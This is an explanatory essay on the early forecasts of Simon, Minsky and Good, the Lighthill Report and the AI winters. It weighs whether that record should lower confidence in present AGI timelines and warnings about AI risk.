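# Failed early AI predictions and the AI winters as a reason to distrust present claims about AGI and AI risk

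## What Simon, Minsky and others forecast, and how it turned out

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a named field of research in the mid-1950s. Within about a dozen years, several of its founders had forecast that machines would match or surpass people in general intelligence, mostly before the end of the twentieth century. Those dates passed without such a machine. The field also went through AI winters, periods when funding and confidence fell sharply.

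Some critics cite this history to argue that present forecasts of when AI will gain new abilities deserve little trust. These include forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do, which older writers call "human-level machine intelligence". Others cite the history to dismiss warnings about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe up to human extinction, as more false alarms. Both arguments depend on what the founders actually forecast. Popular accounts of those forecasts are unreliable because they misdate one famous sentence, drop its context, and repeat a quotation that its supposed author denied.

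### The field after Dartmouth

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College for the following summer. Ten men were to spend two months on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". The organisers hoped for a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including how to make machines use language and form concepts.

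*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) argues that the Dartmouth forecast, though it looks absurd now, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Some of the organisers had built working computers or programming languages. Machines already did calculations that only very skilled people could do, and nobody had good reason to think that parsing an English sentence would be much harder. But the size of the machines was already a reason for doubt. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, held 73,728 bits of memory, and anyone who expected intelligence from machines of that size had to suppose that most of the brain's processing was wasted.

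Symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by hand-written rules, became the dominant approach. Its first landmark was the Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived in December 1955 and wrote with the programmer J. C. Shaw. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* describes it as the first heuristic problem-solving program. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which possibilities to try, so that the program need not try them all. The Logic Theorist searched for a chain of permitted steps that led to the formula it was given to prove. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. A rival school trained networks of simulated neurons. As the historian Thomas Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon all preferred the symbolic approach,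 and they founded the three leading laboratories.

### The ten-year forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh, with a text he had written with Newell, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He forecast that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics credited with considerable aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them.

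Simon also told the audience that there were already machines that "think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. This is the closest thing to an AGI forecast in the lecture, and it has no date. The lecture was more careful in places than its reputation suggests. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its warning that successful heuristic programs were "still very few". The evidence was thin. By 1957, according to an account from the SSRC (the Social Science Research Council), one computer had learned to recognise a simple pattern, another found proofs in logic, and a third played amateurish chess.

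The forecast that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967 is the clearest test, and it came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games in 1997. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that the program written by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960, and that he knew of no program that could play even amateur chess. In 1967 an MIT program, Mac Hack Six, could beat most casual players, which was real progress but far from championship level. ChessBase puts the rating of chess programs at roughly 1400 in 1970, the level of a modest club player, and at almost 4000 today.

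Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem by 1967, but this took longer. In the early 1960s the cyberneticist W. R. Ashby hailed a geometry program for finding a proof, about the angles of an isosceles triangle, that the greatest mathematicians had supposedly missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found the same proof in Pappus, who wrote around 300 AD. By December 2026, computers were clearly discovering and proving important theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong that month, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results.

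The other two forecasts are harder to score. Simon reported in 1957 that a competent judge already found the music of the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, "aesthetically interesting", so a generous reader could say the music forecast was half met when he made it. But Simon named no critics and set no threshold. Computer-written music is commonplace in 2026, and how much of it has considerable aesthetic value remains a matter of taste. Most psychological theories had not become programs by 1967, and they still have not. Gigerenzer and Goldstein record that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. However, Newell and Simon's idea that people solve problems by searching through possibilities with heuristics still shapes research on problem solving.

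### "Any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted sentence, Simon forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Writers usually date the forecast to 1965 and cite *The shape of automation for men and management* (Simon, 1965). But Simon wrote it in 1960, in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, so the twenty years ended in 1980.

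In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of many early forecasts and found that Simon made this one in a passage about the division of labour. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs in rough physical surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, in some kinds of non-routine problem solving, and in face-to-face services. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon had anything like AGI in mind. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the essay's forecasts about who would do which work have held up remarkably well.

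This correction can excuse too much, however. Comparative advantage means that people would keep some jobs even if machines were better at all of them. A manager who types faster than any secretary may still do best to hire one, because the manager's lead is larger in management. Simon wrote that machines would "technologically" be capable of any work, while people would "economically" hold on to certain jobs. The second claim qualifies the picture of mass idleness but not the technical forecast, which Simon repeated in other statements from 1960 quoted in Haigh's Communications of the ACM column. He expected the technical capability to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years", and expected the brain's problem-solving abilities to be duplicated "within the next decade". Simon was forecasting something close to AGI, at least for office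 work, by 1985 at the latest.

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work" did not come true by his deadline, and it still hasn't. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and reported in November 2026, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Those tasks were desk work, and Simon's phrase also covers manual work.

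### Minsky, and a quotation to set aside

Two statements by Minsky are reliably sourced. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that Simon and his colleagues probably agreed. The "may" makes this a mild forecast. Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had done so. His 1967 statement is much firmer. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation from 1967 ends sometime in the 1990s, when computers could beat a chess champion but still could not hold a conversation.

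A third statement, the most extravagant and perhaps the most repeated, comes from Brad Darrach's November 1970 article in *Life* magazine about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", which would then teach itself to genius level within months. Minsky denied saying this. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey and spent much time with Darrach, complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

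The article has other problems. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout, gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, and claimed that Shakey, suitably equipped, could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth. According to the historian Daniel Crevier, the machine could barely negotiate a straight corridor.

None of this proves that Minsky was cautious in 1970. He later liked to cite McCarthy's quip that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest example Muehlhauser could find of him doing so dates from 1981. Still, the 1970 quotation should not count as a forecast, because Minsky disowned it at once and the article that printed it was careless. Leaving it out changes the record less than one might expect, since Minsky made his 1967 prediction in his own book.

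The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". This account calls for similar caution, because it is second-hand and was written twenty-five years after the event. McCarthy did say in 2006 that AI had turned out harder than the Dartmouth group thought.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, stands out among the period's forecasters because he gave numbers with some uncertainty attached and later revised them. He also forecast something more radical than AGI. He expected that a capable enough machine would design a better one, and that an "explosion" of progress would follow.

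In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess was conditional on success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he outlined a plan to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scale it up to that of a human baby at many times the expense, spend a little more to reach the baby Newton, then educate it and ask it for a better design. He gave the date as 1978 and the cost as 10 to the power 8.7 dollars (around 500 million), give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine, which could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", would be built in the twentieth century. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, plus or minus ten years.

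The expected wait was twenty years in 1959, sixteen in 1962 and twenty-four in 1970. Even the last and widest of these ranges ended in 2004 with no such machine, and there is still none in December 2026. The 1965 forecast is a little different from the rest, since calling an event more probable than not allows that it may not happen.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
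| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Met in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed; amply met since, decades late |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | No clear test |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs | 1967 | Not met |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Not met |
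| Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass us "within our lifetime" | None fixed | Not met when Minsky died in 2016 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" within a generation | 1990s | Missed |
| Good, 1959: a really useful artificial brain | 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Not met |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine more probable than not | 2000 | Not met |
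| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Not met |

### Those who doubted

A few prominent men made these forecasts. The great majority of early AI papers contain no forecast of human-level machines, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write about the subject. Some doubters did voice their views, including one who had helped to organise the Dartmouth workshop.

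At a panel discussion in 1961, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called the success of attempts to simulate thought "qualified". Computers were good at long numerical calculations and bad at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. Shannon argued that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", in which no single component has a simple function and groups of components do the work together. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but he thought that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. His hunch about design looks good today, because a modern neural network spreads its work over a great many simulated components, although it runs on digital hardware.

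Neither Minsky nor McCarthy persuaded John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who claimed no expertise in computers. When Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, properly programmed, could read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

Dreyfus, whom the RAND Corporation had hired to assess the work of Newell and Simon (Brey 2001), wrote the fullest critique. He found that game playing, problem solving and translation had each shown early success on easy cases, followed by bold claims and then a stall. He thought further progress in all three depended on pattern recognition, which had brought no easy successes even at the start. He also collected short-range forecasts that had already failed. In August 1957 Erwin Reifler had promised a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance, and in 1960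 Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, had expected machines to be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963.

Dreyfus's explanation was that people can do three things that programs built from discrete, explicit steps could not. A chess player notices an undefended rook without checking every piece in turn, because the whole board influences where attention falls, and only then works through possible moves. A person facing a problem sees which features matter before searching for a solution. A reader understands a word from its context without first settling the meaning of every other word. He held that adding more rules would lead either to an unmanageable number of possibilities or to circularity.

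Researchers in the field took the paper badly. Newell and Simon attacked it, and Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, to show that the paper's errors were "not occasional". Muehlhauser, who later reviewed the dispute expecting to side with the critics of Dreyfus, concluded that Dreyfus was largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues agree but point out that he overreached. Although Dreyfus had the best diagnosis of any sceptic, he forecast poorly beyond the near term. He concluded that "the boundary is near" for digital computers, but by 2014 they could beat any human at chess and produce understandable translations of most texts.

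There is one survey of ordinary researchers' opinions, which Donald Michie conducted in 1972 and published in 1973. It covers 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% chose a date within 20 years, 32% chose 20 to 50 years, and 42% chose more than 50. Nobody seems to have asked how confident they were. The answers are hard to reconcile with Darrach's report that "give us 15 years" was a common remark among AI researchers in 1970, though Darrach may have talked mostly to people at the most ambitious laboratories. They are weaker evidence of opinion at the peak of optimism around 1960, since by 1972 many in the field had seen their own programs stall, and the British government's critical Lighthill Report was a year away. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the 59% who chose dates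 within that period were wrong. The largest single group, who chose more than 50 years, has not yet been proved wrong.

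## What the Lighthill Report and the AI winters show

The usual account of what followed the founders' forecasts fits Britain in the 1970s and the American expert-systems industry of the late 1980s fairly well, but it fits the United States in the 1970s badly, although most of the research was going on there. In this account, researchers promised too much, an official inquiry found that they had not delivered, and governments withdrew the money. After a recovery in the early 1980s, the same thing supposedly happened again. Wikipedia dates the two winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Even where the account fits, the people who withdrew the money were mostly judging particular methods and products.

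### The verdict on machine translation

Machine translation came under official scrutiny first. The director of the National Science Foundation asked for a committee on the subject in April 1964, according to the opening letter of *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In Hutchins's (2014) summary, the committee concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

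In this case, the link between the report's verdict and the loss of funding is strong. Hutchins writes that the report virtually ended machine translation research in the United States, and Nelson (1967), reporting for *Science*, counted only a small number of American institutions with projects. But the committee had judged machine translation as a product and found it worse than human translators. It still recommended automatic dictionaries and other aids for translators, and in the text that the National Academies published, it argued that good research in linguistics "must make use of computers". Hutchins (1996) complained that people remember the report's notoriety better than its contents.

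### What Lighthill argued

Britain's Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge who had never worked in AI, to survey the field. Lighthill finished in 1972 after about two months' work. The council published his survey the next year, with several replies, in the volume known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

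Lighthill's independence is open to doubt. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Haigh goes further in *Communications of the ACM* and argues that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. The laboratory's leading researchers had also fallen out over administrative duties and access to computers, according to Bushell (2025) in *Brain boxes*. Agar also finds that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, which made him unlikely to favour research on intelligence for its own sake.

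Lighthill sorted AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines built for a particular job, such as reading printed characters. Category C used computers to model the nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them. He also called it "building robots", though it included programs as well as physical machines. A chess program or a program that discussed toy blocks belonged there because it mimicked a human ability without doing useful work. Lighthill found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and in the study of the nervous system. He thought the bridge was failing, and that this undermined the case for treating AI as a single field.

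He blamed the disappointments above all on the combinatorial explosion, the growth in the number of possible combinations as a program has more items to combine. Suppose a program answers questions by chaining facts together, and an answer needs five different facts in the right order. With 10 facts there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240 possible chains, and a machine that tries a million chains a second needs 0.03 seconds to try them all. With 100 facts there are about 9 billion chains, which take two and a half hours, and with 1,000 facts there are about 990 trillion, which take 31 years. A computer ten times faster would cut the 31 years to about three, but storing ten times as many facts would multiply the work by about 100,000.

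Faster hardware could not make a program succeed if it searched blindly. The programs that worked did so because people had written into them a great deal of knowledge about one narrow problem. Lighthill's best example was DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements using detailed, hand-coded knowledge of chemistry. He wrote that in chess programs, people supplied the intelligence and the computer supplied speed. To him, a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

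Respected scientists wrote to Lighthill that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. With the founders' record in mind, he replied that it would be wise to compare past predictions with performance first, which is an early version of the argument from failed forecasts.

### The replies

Michie replied that Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the subject. He argued that robots were for testing theories, as wind tunnels are in aeronautics, and that the bridge between aircraft and the flight of birds is aerodynamics, not wind tunnels. He admitted that the equivalent science of intelligence was at "a primitive stage". He also objected that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions, though the United States supported an effort at least twenty times the size of Britain's. Michie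 had a stake in the matter, since he used the same reply to ask for the American computer.

McCarthy, in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, made a similar complaint about the categories. They left no room for what he considered the field's main scientific work, the study of problem solving in its own right, whether the solver is an animal, a person or a machine. He also pointed out, correctly, that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics to reduce it, but this does not show that anyone had heuristics good enough for large, general problems. He conceded that some people had briefly been too optimistic on this point.

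McCarthy also conceded that much of the field had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works. He acknowledged that inventors of supposedly general methods had published predictions that failed because the methods were less general than they thought. He judged that AI had been "only moderately successful".

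Opinion in the other replies did not divide neatly between insiders and outsiders. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, and so did Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended basic research in AI at length but thought that much of the British work was about seven years behind the American. A funder could accept his defence of the research and still doubt that the money should be spent in Britain.

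McCarthy (1990) recalled pointing out to Lighthill, in a 1973 debate at the Royal Institution, that physicists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, a specialist in fluid flow, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. His colleagues did not give up, and McCarthy says they made considerable advances. Because Lighthill was so ready to abandon a hard problem, his judgment of AI is better evidence about whether the research was producing results at the time than about whether its problems could be solved.

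### How Lighthill's own expectations fared

Lighthill looked ahead 25 years, to about 1997. He sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to use a large body of knowledge, in the twentieth century. He was right, and his forecast was better than Minsky's or Good's. The large language models that now fit the description arrived about two decades after the century ended.

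Lighthill was also right about SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about a table of blocks, which had revived many researchers' hopes. He doubted that its methods would extend to a wider world, and they did not. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* that Winograd later said the famous dialogue had been carefully scripted and the program was never reliable, even when dealing with blocks.

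Lighthill did worse on particular applications. He wrote that handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach", but banks had machines reading handwritten cheques before the end of the century. He saw poor prospects for translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable, but they are now everyday products. His forecast that AI would split up and each part would join its field of application is harder to judge. In a 1986 interview that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". The commercial successes of that decade were indeed narrow programs full of specialist knowledge. But American researchers had founded a national AI association in 1979, and by 1991 the standard computer science curriculum listed AI and robotics among ten subjects that every student should study. Today a single model can translate, write software and prove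 theorems, though nobody hand-coded the rules of each subject.

McCarthy bet £250 that chess programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, and lost that year when the chess master David Levy beat the best program of the day. McCarthy also thought that master-level play would require programs that recognised patterns as people do, but Deep Blue reached that level mainly through fast search and a hand-tuned way of scoring positions. Lighthill had described chess programs in much the same way in 1972, but wrongly treated their reliance on these methods as a sign of weakness.

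People who cite Lighthill tend to leave out that he regarded any speculation beyond the year 2000 as too uncertain to mention, let alone to base decisions on. His report therefore cannot be used as evidence against AGI in the twenty-first century.

### Who lost money in the 1970s

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly. According to one history that Muehlhauser consulted, the government ended support in all but two universities. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Lighthill maintained in 1982 that AI at Edinburgh had flourished after his report, with Michie on the sidelines. He had an interest in believing this, but the work there did continue. Funding returned in the early 1980s through a national computing programme named after John Alvey, when Western governments feared Japanese competition. Neither the withdrawal of funding nor its return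 shows whether Lighthill's argument was right.

In the United States, the cause was instead mainly a law restricting military research funding. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. Congress then barred the agency from funding research with no direct military use. It did so because it was worried during the Vietnam War about military influence over universities, not because of any judgement about AI. Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the Mansfield Amendment, the measure historians usually name, first passed in 1969, before Lighthill had begun his report.

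Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that there was no first AI winter. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the computing profession's main society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suggests that a few elite laboratories lost easy funding, and that people came to see this as a decline of the whole field because members of those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

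The membership figures rule out a general departure from AI, but they don't measure funding. SIGART's bulletin later described part of the field as researchers in other areas who thought AI might be relevant to them, and such people can add to a membership list without doing any AI research. The figures also don't show how many members still expected human-level machines. Confidence in that seems to have fallen while the field grew. According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, most researchers had begun to see how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. One of those historians, Nils Nilsson, still calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says overall funding held up despite the new law and the Lighthill report. If a winter requires both funding and confidence to fall sharply, Britain had one in the 1970s, and the United States probably did not, outside machine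 translation and a few famous laboratories.

### The boom and collapse of the 1980s

There is much better evidence for the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules drawn from interviews with human specialists. The best known, XCON, configured orders for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American researchers presented it as an economic threat, and in 1983 the Pentagon's agency, by then called DARPA, returned to AI with its Strategic Computing Initiative, which included a self-driving military vehicle. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

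Some of the people best placed to profit from AI were uneasy. At the 1984 meeting of the American AI association, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case five years away. The autonomous vehicles and the Fifth Generation project would fail, every start-up would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this an "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. McDermott thought this worst case was unlikely, but much of it happened within about five years.

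DARPA gave up its vehicle project at the end of 1987 and moved its computing money towards numerical supercomputing. Companies found that expert systems, which were meant to replace experts, needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems and their rules, which few firms could afford. Communications of the ACM has better figures for the loss of attention than for the loss of money. By 2010, references to artificial intelligence in English-language books had fallen to less than a third of their 1980s peak. In South Korea, however, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

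Muehlhauser concluded that this boom had mainly promised saleable programs for narrow tasks. The collection of forecasts he used contains only three individual forecasts of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Some projects had broader aims, such as Doug Lenat's Cyc, which was meant to encode enough everyday knowledge for a machine to learn the rest by reading. But customers who cancelled expert systems in 1989 did so because of maintenance costs, not because a predicted date for AGI had passed.

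### Judging a method by its funding

The winters are still some evidence about AGI. Lighthill and the disappointed customers of the 1980s found the same weakness in symbolic AI. Its programs worked only where people had supplied detailed knowledge, and supplying it was slow and expensive. That was a good reason to doubt that hand-written rules would soon lead to AGI.

That reason does not carry over automatically to other methods, and funders and researchers were poor judges of which methods deserved funding. Support for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple versions could not do. In her widely used 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich took two sentences to dismiss attempts to build learning programs from random networks, on the grounds that none had succeeded. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that start from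 random settings and learn.

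## Should the record lower confidence in present timelines?

The founders' failures are a good reason to put less trust in any particular date for AGI. Whether they are also a reason to expect AGI later than present forecasters do depends on what caused them. The argument from the record has three premises:

1. Early experts confidently forecast AGI and were wrong.
2. The cause was a lasting tendency of the field, not one mistaken method.
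3. Present forecasters share that tendency.

If all three premises hold, present forecasts deserve less weight than the forecasters' expertise would suggest. The founders' missed dates largely establish the first, at least for the few people who published forecasts. Most of the dispute is about the other two.

### The case for a lasting tendency

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the fullest case for lowering confidence in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She describes a cycle in which a new method succeeds at something narrow, experts forecast rapid progress, funding arrives, and then progress stalls. This happened with symbolic programs, expert systems and the neural networks of the 1980s, so she does not think any single method can be to blame. Haigh doubts that AI funding fell in 1970s America, but Mitchell's argument depends only on the repeated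 overconfidence. She finds it even in Claude Shannon, who doubted the methods of the day but in 1961 still expected laboratories to produce, within 10 or 15 years, something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame".

Mitchell thinks AI predictions have failed because people, including experts, misunderstand intelligence. They treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which the engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared to saying that a monkey's first climb up a tree was progress towards landing on the moon. They assume that what is hard for people is hard for machines, although computers mastered chess long before they could navigate a crowded pavement. They name tests after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", and then take a high score as proof of the ability. They also assume that a computer as powerful as a brain would need only the right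 software to match human intelligence, but much of human thought may depend on having a body.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argued that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s, "and I believe again now". He thought AGI was possible in principle but much further off than most commentators supposed. One of his reasons was that when people see a machine do a task, they assume it can do everything else that a person who does that task can do. For example, an image-labelling program of 2017 could caption a photograph "people playing Frisbee in the park" but could not answer whether a person can eat a Frisbee.

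Brooks also complained that people extend a run of growth without asking what drives it. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more years of doubling would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because customers already had room for all their music. Brooks knew of no process that would make AI improve at a steady rate. He regarded the success of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, as an isolated event that had taken thirty years.

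Much of what Brooks and Mitchell found missing has since appeared. Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Epoch AI records that by the end of 2025 the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults and requests from software projects, was 80.9%. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Leading chatbots can answer the Frisbee questions. In mid-2021 Mitchell could still write that the field advanced "in relatively narrow areas", but that describes today's models poorly. She expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue but gave no date, and no winter has come yet.

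They had a stronger case about machines in the physical world. Mitchell opens with the self-driving cars that several companies had promised for 2020, and with Elon Musk's 2019 promise of over a million such cars within a year. Neither promise was met on time. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, now gives more than half a million rides a week. But that month California barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

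The errors Mitchell describes are real and help explain the founders' optimism, but they do not show that the next forecast will be too early. Brooks accurately described the programs of 2017, but anyone who inferred from this that their gaps would take decades to close was wrong about several of them.

### What the collected forecasts show

If the tendency is lasting, it should appear in forecasts from different periods. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such patterns in a database that the Singularity Institute had compiled from literature published since 1950. Of its 257 predictions about AI, 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range.

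The most common prediction was that AGI would arrive in about 15 to 25 years. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 gave dates 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts. Experts and non-experts predicted almost identical waiting times, and the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that experts expect AGI just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

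"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To", a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, gives a reason to expect poor forecasts of when AGI will arrive. People become good at a judgement when they make it often and soon learn whether they were right, but someone who forecasts AGI may never find out. The paper concludes that everyone should be much less certain about any date, not that the dates should be later.

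The data support that conclusion better than they support a lasting bias. About two thirds of the experts gave an answer outside the popular range. Forecasts with similar waiting times can also differ in accuracy. A forecast of twenty years was wrong in 1960, but the same forecast made in 2010 was for 2030, which has not yet arrived.

Muehlhauser has a more basic objection, that such collections draw too heavily on a few narrow groups. He sorted 65 individual forecasts from a collection that began with the same institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Three groups supplied 46 of them: 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews by one man, Alexander Kruel, in 2011 and 2012. One of the futurists had co-founded the institute, and most of the interviews appeared on a website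 it had created. A search among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts.

The collection has only five forecasts from the founders, and most of the rest come from a few later circles. This matters for the second premise because such a collection cannot show that successive generations of AI researchers made the same mistake. Muehlhauser also found signs that researchers had learned from the first failure. In 1982, with expert systems booming, Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that the field was "being whipsawed by our history" and worried that romantic expectations would again end in disappointment.

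### Do present forecasters share the fault?

Good called his date a guess, and Simon and Newell generalised from a handful of programs. Many present forecasts rest on more than that. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy, which Scott Alexander explains for lay readers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, starts from the computing power of the human brain. It estimates how much more computing it would take to train a machine of that power, then projects how fast computing will get cheaper and how much people will be willing to spend. In the model, AGI becomes likely around the time someone can afford the training. The model's middle estimate was 2052, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own to 2040.

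A method like this lets critics challenge each number separately. But Armstrong and Sotala had already pointed out that forecasts based on computing power work only if AGI needs no new insight, because nobody knows how to predict when an insight will come. Cotra argues at length that computing power will matter most. If she is wrong, good data on chip prices will not make her predicted date reliable.

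Several forecasting methods now predict that AGI will arrive sooner than they previously did. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models based on computing power. The median forecast in the latest large survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median in a survey only a year before. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still consider the methods immature, partly because so few forecasts have come due that nobody can check how well calibrated the forecasters are.

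Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, doubt that technical expertise settles the matter. They think the disagreement comes largely from beliefs about history, such as whether technology grows exponentially or follows an S-curve that flattens out. They also suspect that surveys attract people who already take AGI seriously. Sceptics who fit curves have also made wrong forecasts. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of exponential forecasts, fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

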